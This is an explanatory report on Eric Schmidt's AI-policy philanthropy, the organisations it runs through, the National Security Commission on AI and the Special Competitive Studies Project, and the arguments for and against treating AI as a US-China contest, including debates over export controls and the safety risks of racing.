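# Eric Schmidt's philanthropy and the national-security strand of AI policy funding

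## Who is Eric Schmidt, and through which organisations does he fund AI policy?

Eric Schmidt is an American businessman who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and has since become a large private funder of artificial intelligence (AI) work. He and his wife, Wendy Schmidt, have paid for a Washington think tank, technology staff in government and academic AI research. The policy side of this giving treats AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China. On this view (the competition agenda, for short), the government's main task is to stay ahead by spending on research, attracting talent, putting AI to military use and imposing export controls. Export controls are government limits on selling a technology abroad, here mostly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Some other large donors have a different main concern; Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes its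 AI grants chiefly to prevent disasters. Both sides discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them.

Schmidt earned a doctorate at Berkeley in 1982 and was running the software company Novell when Google's founders recruited him. After a decade as Google's chief executive, he served as executive chairman and then as a technical adviser until February 2020. His government posts overlapped with his time at Google. He sat on President Obama's council of science advisers, led the Defense Department's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020, and from 2018 chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created. Since March 2025 he has been chief executive of the rocket maker Relativity Space, in which he holds a controlling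 stake. He also chairs SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company that split from Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2022. On a witness form that the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) published, he declared "numerous investments", roles at several technology companies and directorships of six charitable bodies. The wealth behind his and his wife's giving has grown fast. *Risk Capital in Action* (2022) put the couple's fortune at just over $27 billion, and Bloomberg's 2026 estimate for Schmidt is about $64 billion.

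### The organisations

Much of the couple's giving runs through Hillspire, the Schmidts' family office, a private company that manages their money and affairs. According to job advertisements on Jobera's *Schmidt Entities*, Hillspire serves both the family's investments and its foundations, with shared lawyers, accountants and personnel staff for more than 700 employees. The organisations below are legally separate but share much of their administration.

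Eric and Wendy Schmidt created Schmidt Futures in 2017, according to the Schmidt Ocean Institute press release *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Announce New $1 Billion Philanthropic Commitment*. Schmidt Futures is a limited liability company (LLC), not a charity. It backed researchers, fellowships and policy work, and covered the pay of two people in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president.

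It is only partly clear what became of Schmidt Futures after 2024. In their launch statement for Schmidt Sciences, the couple wrote that the new organisation "evolved from the core science work" of Schmidt Futures, whose website has a notice that some of its programmes and grantees now belong to Schmidt Sciences. The grants database Granted AI calls the change a rebranding, which is probably too strong, since both first-hand accounts describe a transfer of part of the work. There are signs that little remains. Thomas Kalil, the chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, founded a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, in 2024. The author note on Wendy Schmidt's *Three centuries of science is something to celebrate* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and two other bodies as organisations she co-founded, but not Schmidt Futures. None of this amounts to a formal closure, and it is uncertain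 whether the company still legally exists.

The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation houses much of the couple's science and policy work. It is a private foundation, meaning a charity with one main source of money that accepts stricter rules than other charities in return for its tax exemption. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, says the Fund was formed in 2014, but ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* includes a tax return for 2013, when the Fund took in $279 million in contributions. The Fund and Schmidt Futures were never wholly distinct. For example, the Fund's 2018 return lists Kalil among its paid staff.

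Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) on 5 October 2021 to carry on the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) gives its purpose as making recommendations that "strengthen America's long-term global competitiveness" as AI and other technologies change security, the economy and society. Its model was a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller set up in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. SCSP's *What We Do* presents 2025 to 2030 as the critical window. Of the 24 people with biographies on SCSP's team page, 15 had worked for the NSCAI, including the chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, and the heads of operations, law and communications.

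SCSP's legal parent has probably changed. The footer of the 2021 press release describes SCSP as a private foundation and a subsidiary of the "Schmidt Innovation Fund", evidently the Schmidt Fund. The Fund's tax returns for 2021 to 2024 are consistent with this, since they all list SCSP executives among its own staff. An early recruitment notice, SCSP's *Research and Analysis Assistant*, also uses the phrase "private foundation". By March 2026, SCSP's *Associate Director of Technology Leadership (Robotics)* (2026) used "private operating foundation" instead, which means a private foundation that spends mainly on programmes it runs itself. An events listing from May 2026, Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, names the parent as "The Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation", with the money still coming through the Schmidt Fund.

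All of this would be consistent with SCSP moving from the Fund to a new operating foundation some time after the 2024 return. But only the events listing names the new parent, and neither SCSP's description of itself nor the Fund's returns confirm it. SCSP's *Director of Operations*, an undated job advertisement, instead calls Hillspire "the parent organization". That is most likely loose wording for the office that handles the administration.

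The Schmidts founded **Schmidt Sciences**, a research funder, in 2024. It supports work on AI and computing, astrophysics, biosciences, climate and how science operates. Its *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* lists new AI fellowships and grants as recent as October 2026. According to its *FAQs*, it is an LLC that is also a tax-exempt nonprofit and a subsidiary of the Schmidt Fund.

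**America's Frontier Fund** has a looser tie to Schmidt. It came to public notice in 2022 as a nonprofit that invests in technologies such as chips because it believes the country needs them and private investors neglect them. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and institutions, connects it to Schmidt through a shared executive, Jordan Blashek, who was vice president of business formation at Schmidt Futures. That is evidence of a relationship, but it doesn't show how much Schmidt money the fund holds.

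| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Futures | 2017 | LLC, not a charity | Talent, science and policy programmes | Science work moved to Schmidt Sciences; legal status uncertain |
| The Schmidt Fund | By 2013 | Private foundation | Houses much of the couple's science and policy work | Active; $1.59 billion in assets at the end of 2024 |
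| SCSP | October 2021 | Private foundation; "operating foundation" in recent advertisements | Recommendations on US competitiveness in AI and other technologies | Active; parent probably a newer operating foundation |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2024 | Nonprofit LLC owned by the Schmidt Fund | Research funding, including AI | Active |
| America's Frontier Fund | Public by 2022 | Nonprofit investment fund | Investment in strategic technologies | Extent of Schmidt's backing unclear |

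### What the legal form changes

An LLC can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, can buy shares in companies as easily as it gives money away, and need not publish its grants. Outsiders usually learn of a grant from Schmidt Futures only when Schmidt Futures or the recipient announces it, or a journalist finds it. However, an LLC's owners get no charitable deduction for money they put into the company, only for what it then gives to a charity.

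Schmidt Sciences is also an LLC, but it appears to be owned by a charity, the Schmidt Fund. When a charity is the sole owner of an LLC, US tax law normally treats the two as one body, so the charity's return includes the LLC's spending. The Schmidt Fund's 2024 filing fits this pattern, since its best-paid employee, at $683,667, is Stuart Feldman, whom it lists as president of Schmidt Sciences. Moving the science programmes out of Schmidt Futures therefore probably made them easier to follow, whatever the reason for the move.

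A private foundation must file Form 990-PF every year, a public return that lists its assets, grants and best-paid staff. It must also pay out roughly 5% of the value of its investments each year. Other charities may spend a limited part of their budgets on lobbying, but a private foundation in effect may not lobby in the ordinary sense. If it spends money to influence legislation, it owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending owes 5%. If the foundation doesn't correct the matter, its tax rises to 100%.

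This rule does little to restrict a think tank whose purpose is to advise the government, because it applies only to legislation, meaning the acts of Congress and of state and local lawmakers. It doesn't cover decisions by executive agencies. The Commerce Department writes most export controls as regulations, so a foundation can press for tighter chip rules as much as it likes. The law also exempts nonpartisan research. A report may endorse a particular bill if it lays out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves and does not urge them to contact their representatives. Another exemption covers technical advice that a congressional committee has requested in writing.

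SCSP's team page lists two senior directors of government affairs, both former legislative directors at the NSCAI. The rules allow such posts, which suggest that SCSP stays close to Congress despite the ban on lobbying. Moving SCSP to an operating foundation would not loosen the rules, because an operating foundation files the same form and faces the same ban. The move might make SCSP's costs easier for outsiders to see, since they would appear in a smaller organisation's accounts.

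### What the Schmidt Fund's filings show

The Fund has grown quickly. These are the figures that ProPublica extracts from its returns, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 335.3 | 50.1 | 1,055.7 |
| 2021 | 359.5 | 60.2 | 1,715.6 |
| 2022 | 23.3 | 160.4 | 1,117.7 |
| 2023 | 233.7 | 254.7 | 1,403.0 |
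| 2024 | 255.3 | 315.9 | 1,589.5 |

Disbursements rose more than sixfold in four years. The 2024 figure is about four times what the 5% rule would demand of a foundation this size, so the Fund is not just parking money. (The drop in assets in 2022 is far larger than that year's deficit of $60 million, and probably reflects a fall in the value of its investments.)

These totals cover science, education and much else, so the $316 million is far larger than Schmidt's AI policy budget. Cause IQ's summary of the 2022 return names three programmes that the Fund ran itself: SCSP, Rise and Convergent Research. Rise supports talented teenagers around the world. Convergent Research sets up small organisations to tackle neglected scientific problems, and it received a gift of $9.2 million that year. Two further grants, of about $1.4 million each, went to research on school education. Granted AI counts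 518 organisations that have received money from the Fund, with a median grant of $174,000.

It is harder to establish how much of the Fund's spending goes to SCSP. Cause IQ's summary gives no amount for the project, and ProPublica's figures do not divide the Fund's spending by programme, though they do allow a rough range. Five people on SCSP's team page appear in the Fund's 2022 list of best-paid staff. Together they were paid almost $2 million, with Bajraktari paid the most at $579,500. That total is a low minimum for SCSP's cost because it excludes all other staff, offices, travel and events.

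Granted AI puts the Fund's grants in 2024 at $244.1 million and its total disbursements at $315.9 million. The difference, about $72 million, is roughly what the Fund spent on its own programmes and overheads, including the staff of Schmidt Sciences. If SCSP was still inside the Fund that year, as the staff list suggests, its budget came out of that sum, so it cost at most about $72 million. The true cost is therefore probably in the millions or low tens of millions of dollars a year, a small part of what the Fund spends.

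## What is the case for treating AI as a contest with China?

The competition agenda took shape in the NSCAI, the commission that Schmidt chaired. Congress set its mandate in section 1051 of the annual defence authorisation act, which the commissioners recount in the preface to their *Final Report*. Congress wanted advice on developing AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". It told the commissioners to examine competitiveness, ways of keeping a technological advantage, research, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. The mandate already contained the idea of a contest, since Congress asked how the United States could keep its advantage without asking whether that was the right goal.

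Members of Congress, the defence secretary and the commerce secretary chose the 15 members of the National Security Commission on AI, according to The Washington Times (2021). Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. ETCentric's *National Security Commission on AI Pinpoints Chinese Threat* lists four members who held senior posts at large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy of Amazon.

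The commission started work in the spring of 2019 and published advice throughout its term, because the commissioners thought AI was moving too fast for a single report. It issued an initial report that July and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, with memorandums in between. The commissioners also drafted bills and executive orders so that officials wouldn't have to write their own, and Congress had already enacted some of these proposals by the time the final report appeared. That report ran to 756 pages. The commissioners approved it by a public vote on 1 March 2021, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

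### Secrecy and industry seats

The commission held none of its plenary or working-group meetings in public during its first year, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and open government. EPIC sued in 2019 for access to the commission's records and meetings. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, quotes a commentator who complained that outsiders knew only that the members had met and discussed AI.

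EPIC won two rulings against the commission. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, McFadden (2019) refused to dismiss EPIC's claims under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's existing records. The harder question was whether an agency could also be an advisory committee, which must announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers without waiting for a request. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) held that it could, and that the commission had to follow the rules for both. The two sides settled in July 2021, four months after the commission's final report, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

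In the report's preface, the commissioners say they are committed to transparency and cite five public plenary sessions lasting about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages released under information requests and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. EPIC credits its lawsuit with forcing the commission to hold public meetings and release thousands of pages. The dates support EPIC's account. By June 2020 the commission had published its initial report and its first interim report, so the public gained access after the main direction was set. Earlier openness might not have changed that direction much, given what Congress had asked for, but critics could have contested the details sooner.

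The complaint about industry membership is harder to settle. Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell cloud computing to the government, and the commission recommended that the government buy and use far more AI. No commissioners came from companies that make chips or chip-making machines, which lose sales when the government restricts exports. Schmidt's own investments drew separate complaints. In the commission's defence, much of the country's AI expertise was inside those four companies in 2019, and all 15 members, including the career officials and academics, agreed on the final text. The membership is a reason to check the commission's argument carefully, but doesn't make it wrong.

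### What the commission recommended

The report has 16 chapters of recommendations and a set of "blueprints" with detailed steps for each department. These are the main proposals:

| Area | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Civil research | Double federal AI research spending every year until it reaches $32 billion in 2026; triple the number of national AI research institutes |
| Military and intelligence | Make both "AI-ready" by 2025; raise defence AI research to $8 billion a year |
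| Talent | A government academy for technologists, a part-time reserve corps, and green cards for foreigners who earn science doctorates at American universities |
| Chips | Stay at least two generations ahead of China; a 40% tax credit for building chip factories |
| Export controls | Work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the machines that print advanced circuits |
| Coordination | A White House technology council under the vice president |
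| Limits on use | Only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons; staff of security agencies get a way to report irresponsible uses of AI |

The best-known number is $40 billion for federal AI research and development. The commissioners called it a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending to follow, as VentureBeat reported. They compared the effort to building the interstate highways in the 1950s.

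It is unclear what period the $40 billion covers, but it is probably a yearly level. The $32 billion for civil research and the $8 billion for defence research add up to exactly that amount. It can't be the total for the plan, because annual doubling that ends at $32 billion in 2026 implies a start of about $1 billion in 2021 and a total of $62 billion over the five years from 2022. If $40 billion is a yearly level, the commission was asking for much more than that overall.

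### The argument in steps

The report is long, but the reasoning behind it is fairly simple:

1. AI will decide which countries hold economic and military power.
2. China is close behind the United States, and its government directs the effort.
3. Companies, left to themselves, will invest too little in what the country needs.
4. Therefore the government must spend on research, recruit talent, put AI to military use and restrict exports to China.

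The measures in the conclusion don't all need the same justification. Research grants and visas for scientists could be worth having even if China had no AI industry, but export controls make sense only if Chinese progress harms or endangers the United States. Someone could reject the idea of a contest and still accept about half of the commission's programme.

### Does AI decide national power?

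The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) says that no historical comparison for AI is adequate. It describes AI as broader than a single weapon such as the stealth bomber, and broader even than electricity, though it borrows Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields". The commissioners' evidence was mostly about threats. The chapter list in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) starts with emerging dangers and goes on to warfare, autonomous weapons and intelligence. Their argument, which in 2021 was largely a forecast, was that a military without AI could not defend itself against one that had it, because attacks would come too fast for people to handle alone.

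Schmidt now cites the war in Ukraine to support his case. He spoke about it at SCSP's exposition in Washington in the week before 13 May 2026 (SCSP, 2026). In the transcript on Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he calls Ukraine "the laboratory for future war". He said that soldiers at the front spend at least 50 days in foxholes while drones bring them food and water, and that anything that moves is destroyed. He concluded that the United States should shift money from tanks and artillery to automated systems on land, at sea and in the air.

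Schmidt's account of the fighting in Ukraine is good evidence that drones and automation matter in war, although he has a company there and is not a neutral witness. It is weaker evidence that a *lead* in AI decides who wins, because he also says that both sides keep improving their drones and that the front is largely frozen. If rivals copy each other this quickly, the result may be a stalemate in which a lead of a few months is not very useful, though being years behind is still dangerous.

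### How close is China?

The commission claimed in 2021 that China was a peer in many areas of AI, led in some applications and could overtake the United States within a decade. It cited China's national AI plan, state support for favoured companies and those companies' close ties to the armed forces. That same week, Xi Jinping was preparing a new five-year plan aimed at technological independence from the West, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021). The commissioners also worried that an American lead in chip design could vanish in a war, because most of the world's best chips came from Taiwan, about 110 miles from the Chinese coast.

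Schmidt's estimates of the American lead over China in AI have shifted considerably, and not always in the same direction. In November 2017, while still chairman of Alphabet, he predicted in a speech that the lead would last five more years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to a news report reproduced in techyes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017). Sometime before the end of 2024, he came to believe that China was two to two and a half years behind. He withdrew that figure in a Bloomberg interview, which CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* excerpts without a date. The interview was about his new book, so it probably dates from November 2024. He said that new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, had appeared "in the last couple of weeks", and he thought China had caught up or was very close. In November 2024 he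 also told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) described as a shift from his earlier position at the same forum.

In the May 2026 talk, Schmidt recalled that a year earlier he had returned to a longer estimate, saying China was one to two years behind. He then said that "the most recent analysis is China's within 6 months". He repeated the estimate of about six months at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco on 22 October 2026, according to *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), a short Chinese-language item in the state newspaper China Daily.

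Two of these revisions came within weeks of an impressive Chinese release. Qwen and a rival model prompted the one in 2024, and DeepSeek V4 prompted the one in May 2026, a week after its release. This suggests he was reacting to the latest news more than measuring a steady trend. His advice hardly changed with his estimates. He called for national effort both when he expected the lead to last five years and when he put it at six months.

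Still, others give similar figures for 2026. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also put the American lead at about six months when he appeared at Harvard in October with SCSP's chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind in testimony that Brookings published in 2026. He saw a clear American lead in mathematics, coding and long tasks that a model carries out on its own. President Trump, however, says the United States is leading "by a lot" in a clip that opens a June podcast from Brookings (2026). On balance the evidence favours a gap of months, at least for the strongest models.

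A single number for the gap between the United States and China leaves out a lot, though, because China can be half a year behind in models and much further behind in the chips that run them. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compares the countries layer by layer, from hardware upwards, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. The study recommends humility because the technology upsets the accepted picture every few months.

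### Are chip controls still working?

Schmidt helped bring about the export controls. In the May 2026 talk he said that during his time at the NSCAI he "worked really hard" with the first Trump administration and the Biden administration to limit China's access to hardware. He remained proud of the result but thought the policy was "largely beginning to not work". He said Chinese developers had got close to the best American models with the Ascend chip, a weaker processor made by Huawei, using new software techniques to make up for the chip's delays and design limits. A clip of the remark trended online in China in June. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, confirmed that the clip was genuine but called Schmidt SCSP's former chairman, although his hosts at the talk had introduced him as its current one.

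Other evidence from 2026 shows that the controls still hurt Chinese laboratories. Chan told Congress that the laboratories, especially the start-ups, were short of computing power, partly because of the controls and partly because they had less capital. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Asia Society's first-hand report on China's main AI conference, gives a similar account from Chinese practitioners, who repeatedly placed Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

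Two generations is the same margin the commission asked for in 2021, though the comparison is loose because the commission meant chip manufacturing. But if the United States and its allies have roughly kept the chip lead the commission wanted, and China is still only six months behind in models, then a chip lead gives less of an advantage in AI than the commission hoped. Defenders of the controls can reply that without them there might be no gap at all. Nobody can test that, so Schmidt's remark is best read as a judgement that the controls now delay China by months rather than years. This is awkward for the competition agenda, because export controls depend more than any other measure on the idea of a contest.

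### Do companies invest too little?

The commissioners thought that commercial priorities were narrowing AI research and drawing scientists away from universities. They wanted public money to broaden the research again and to give people outside the largest companies access to computing power. In a March 2021 interview with the Hoover Institution, Schmidt discussed the government's proper role and cited 5G mobile networks as a technology in which the United States had fallen short.

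The premise has held up poorly as a claim about total investment, and private finance has turned out to be one of the main American advantages. Schmidt said in May 2026 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs around $50 billion, and that the largest are now one or two gigawatts. One private data centre can therefore cost more than the $40 billion that the commission recommended for federal research. In a second transcript of the talk, CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he also argues that money limits AI more than energy does, and that American capital markets can raise sums that Europe's cannot. By Chan's figures, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, which would pay for roughly one one-gigawatt data centre at Schmidt's price.

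The premise is stronger when applied to specific things that companies have little reason to buy. Schmidt said that during his years as a Pentagon adviser, the military had essentially no large data centres for classified work. It now plans to build them. He also said that he had found enough training data for battlefield AI only in Ukraine, which keeps it secret, and he wanted the American military to produce its own through live drone competitions. University research is probably another example, since a company can't easily profit from findings that everyone may use. These gaps support a narrower programme than one modelled on the interstate highways.

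### Is China running the same race?

Some critics accept that China is strong in AI but doubt that it is trying to do the same thing as the United States. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, the web page for a June 2026 podcast, introduces a discussion between Chan, R. David Edelman and the host, Ryan Hass, about why the two countries have chosen different strategies. According to Chan's testimony, China's 2017 national plan and newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to put AI into factories, hospitals, drug discovery, schools and government offices. American labs have focused on ever more capable general models, with AGI as the goal. If that is right, a six-month lead at the frontier measures progress toward a goal that China is only partly pursuing.

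Schmidt has largely accepted the critics' description of China. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, Schmidt (2025) wrote that China was "pursuing a different path". He cited its target of 90% AI integration across key sectors by 2030, and a survey in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, against 37% of American workers. The survey measured how often people use AI, not what they gain from it. But he drew the opposite lesson to the critics'. He argued that China's different path means the United States has to compete in adoption and in openly released models as well as at the frontier, or else risk "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era".

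This reply has some force, because different goals don't rule out rivalry. Chan himself notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. At the 2026 conference that the Asia Society's writers attended, Xi presented open-source AI as a public good, and China promoted a programme to build AI infrastructure in poorer countries. That could be generosity, a bid for influence or both. The press also reported that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its own most advanced models, which would suggest that it has a strategic interest in them.

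However, the reply also makes the competition agenda very hard to refute, because it treats China's work on either frontier models or ordinary uses as a reason to compete. The critics' point is better read as being about which policies to use. Export controls and a chip lead do little about a rival whose strength lies in cheap models and fast adoption. The useful measures against that strength are training workers, helping small companies use AI and releasing good open models, and the United States could do all of these without presenting them as competition with China.

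### Does the race make AI more dangerous?

The most serious objection is about safety. If each country believes it must stay ahead, its developers have a reason to skip tests and release systems they don't yet understand, and each step by one side pushes the other to move faster. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts said the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff". Sullivan, who does not object to competing, warned at Harvard that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety.

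In March 2025 Schmidt joined Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in warning against a government crash programme to build superintelligence. They argued that such a project could backfire, because a rival that saw the United States about to gain permanent dominance would have a strong reason to sabotage it (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*).

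He made the danger more concrete in a talk at SCSP's exposition in June 2025, which Fortune (2025) covered. In his scenario, a competitor is about six months behind the United States. If AI past a certain level improves itself faster and faster, the side that is behind can never close even that small a gap, and it may consider bombing its opponent's data centres while it still can. The six-month gap was hypothetical in 2025, but a year later Schmidt gave it as his actual estimate of how far behind China was.

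Whether the scenario is realistic depends mostly on how fast AI would improve at the most advanced levels. Explosive progress would make a small lead very valuable but also dangerous to hold, so supporters of the agenda can't easily claim both that a few months are decisive and that racing for them is safe. Steadier progress would make a small lead safer but much less valuable, which would weaken the case for hurrying.

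They have three replies. The first is that if the United States slowed down alone, a government less open about its failures would take the lead. The second is that a country needs a comfortable lead before it can be cautious. That argument was stronger when Schmidt put the gap at two years than it is now, since a lead of six months leaves little time to stop and check anything. The third is that the commission never proposed pursuing speed at the expense of everything else. Its report had chapters on the reliability of AI systems and on civil liberties, and it wanted the United States to seek commitments from Russia and China that humans would keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons. But it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it did not trust Russia or China to comply.

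The most widely supported reply in 2026 is that a country can compete and cooperate at once. Raimondo (2026), in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, argues for beating China on the technology while working with it on the risks. She was commerce secretary when the Biden administration imposed its chip controls, so it would be hard to call her soft on China. Schmidt has taken a similar line, including in China. In Shanghai in July 2025, he called for international coordination on enforceable safety limits, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Joins a Fireside Chat at 2025 WAIC* (2025), a release by China's state news agency on Kyodo News PR Wire.

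In May 2026 Schmidt said he was unsure that a formal agreement with China on AI would hold, because each side might secretly build something better and then break the deal to get ahead. He compared this to the problem facing members of the oil cartel OPEC. Open models make the problem worse, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download and alter it, including a terrorist, whereas an American company that runs its own system can cut off a customer who misuses it. Henry Kissinger, Schmidt's friend and co-author, had pressed before his death for unofficial talks with China on AI, and these continue. Schmidt also welcomed the Trump administration's interest in starting talks. Trump and Xi planned to meet late that September (Hendrix 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

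In China Daily's account of the San Francisco event, Schmidt goes further, saying that the competition is not zero-sum and China is not an enemy, and predicting that most countries will end up using Chinese models. The account paraphrases him without quoting him, and a state newspaper has an obvious interest in remarks like these, so the May recording is the better guide to his views. The two accounts are compatible, because a contest can be worth winning and still leave both sides worse off if they run it recklessly. In 2021 the commission set out budgets, dates and draft laws for competing with China, but Schmidt has offered nothing as specific for an agreement with it.

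## What does the Special Competitive Studies Project ask the government to do?

SCSP, like the NSCAI before it, produces detailed proposals for competing with China. In its most ambitious proposal, in January 2025, it urged Donald Trump's incoming team to start several crash programmes for AGI. Two months later Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that argues against such a programme.

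### From public commission to private project

In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, Bajraktari told a Senate forum on AI that he and Schmidt founded SCSP at Henry Kissinger's urging. In SCSP's launch announcement, Kissinger endorsed the project and called for "deep analysis and urgent action", and Schmidt said that the government cannot be passive about new technology "but it needs help".

SCSP is modelled on Kissinger's Special Studies Project, which received money from the Rockefeller family's foundation and gathered prominent people into panels on defence, foreign policy, the economy and other subjects. Its defence panel reported in January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and called for much higher military spending. SCSP credits the project with shaping Eisenhower's policies and both parties' presidential campaigns in 1960, which may overstate its influence.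 The model's appeal is that a rich family can pay experts to write a programme before an election, and whoever wins can adopt it. SCSP has its own panels on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology.

People from the NSCAI no longer make up most of SCSP's staff. By August 2026, SCSP's *Who We Are* listed 44 staff, of whom 12 had worked for the commission. But those 12 still include four of the six staff ranked vice president or higher. Many of the newer staff come from the intelligence agencies, the military and Congress. The senior director for intelligence, for example, spent 32 years at the CIA. One foreign policy director came from Schmidt Futures and Schmidt Sciences.

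SCSP has a four-member board of advisers with experience under both parties. Robert Work was the NSCAI's vice chair, and Michèle Flournoy was the Pentagon's head of policy under President Obama. Nadia Schadlow was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mac Thornberry, a Republican, chaired the House Armed Services Committee. SCSP also lists 86 past and present expert advisers, including Condoleezza Rice, five former NSCAI commissioners, the investors Ben Horowitz and Reid Hoffman, and Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden. Being on the list doesn't mean that an adviser agrees with any particular proposal.

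Another name on it is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he predicted AGI by about 2027 and a government project to build what came next. SCSP later became interested in such projects too. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares his essays with *Vision for Competitiveness*, a strategy SCSP had published a month before them. It concludes that Aschenbrenner was probably influential, but that mainstream security circles in Washington were already moving in a similar direction.

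### Is Schmidt still the chair?

Little evidence supports IT之家's June 2026 description of Schmidt as SCSP's former chairman. His hosts called him the chair in May, and so does Aspen Security Forum's *Eric Schmidt*, an undated speaker biography that was online in July.

An older version of SCSP's team page names Schmidt as chair and Bajraktari as chief executive. The text of the August 2026 version names neither, but Bajraktari was certainly still running the organisation, so the omission is weak evidence that Schmidt has left. The Chinese report calls Schmidt the "former" chair without giving a source, so he is probably still the chair.

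### Reports, shows and an exposition

SCSP publishes reports, shorter memos to officials and a newsletter. It also makes *Strait Forward*, a podcast about Taiwan, and *The President's Tech Brief*, a twice-weekly live show on technology and security that Bajraktari presents with a colleague. Coursera lists three SCSP courses. SCSP's subjects have spread well beyond AI. The ten recent reports on its home page in October 2026 include studies of electric cars, nuclear fusion and China's commercial space industry, and a survey of American attitudes to AI with the polling company Gallup.

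The largest activity is the AI+ Expo, a free-standing technology fair in Washington. The 2026 edition ran from 6 to 9 May. Bajraktari (2026), in *The Countdown is On*, promised exhibitors an audience of more than 20,000 people from government, universities and industry. SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027*, a sales page for the next edition, lists more than 18,000 registered attendees, over 600 speakers and 200 exhibitors. The 2027 fair will last two days instead of four.

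SCSP's published programme for its 2026 Expo listed the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the energy department's under secretary for science and a Commerce Department under secretary as speakers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia gave demonstrations. Day-long sessions covered Taiwan, India and the lessons of the war in Ukraine, and members of the armed forces raced drones against AI pilots. Companies sponsor the Expo and take exhibition space, so Schmidt probably doesn't pay for all of it.

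An event like this gives SCSP access to officials who would never read a 100-page study. They spend a day alongside the people who wrote it and the companies that would carry out its recommendations. The companies benefit too, because they meet the government buyers whom SCSP is urging to spend more on AI.

### Government affairs without lobbying

Four of SCSP's 44 staff work in government affairs. As a private foundation, SCSP may not lobby for legislation, but tax law defines lobbying narrowly. A conversation with a member of Congress counts as lobbying only if it refers to a specific legislative proposal, whether or not it is a bill yet, and takes a view on it. Staff can therefore brief congressional offices on Chinese robotics, hand out a new report or invite a senator to the Expo, so long as they don't ask for support for a particular measure.

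SCSP has to be more careful when it wants something that needs a law, such as a new national bank. It can recommend the bank in a balanced study, but a letter asking a senator to vote for a bill creating the bank would normally break the rule.

SCSP now works even more closely with lawmakers. SCSP (2026) announced a National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing in March 2026. Its co-chairs are Bajraktari and two sitting senators, Republican Ted Budd of North Carolina and Democrat Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. The members include a General Motors executive and the founder of the robotics company Mytra, according to a copy of the announcement from SCSP. The final report is due in March 2027. If the commission recommends a law, the two senators can introduce the bill themselves without SCSP having to lobby anyone. The exemption for nonpartisan research probably covers the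 report.

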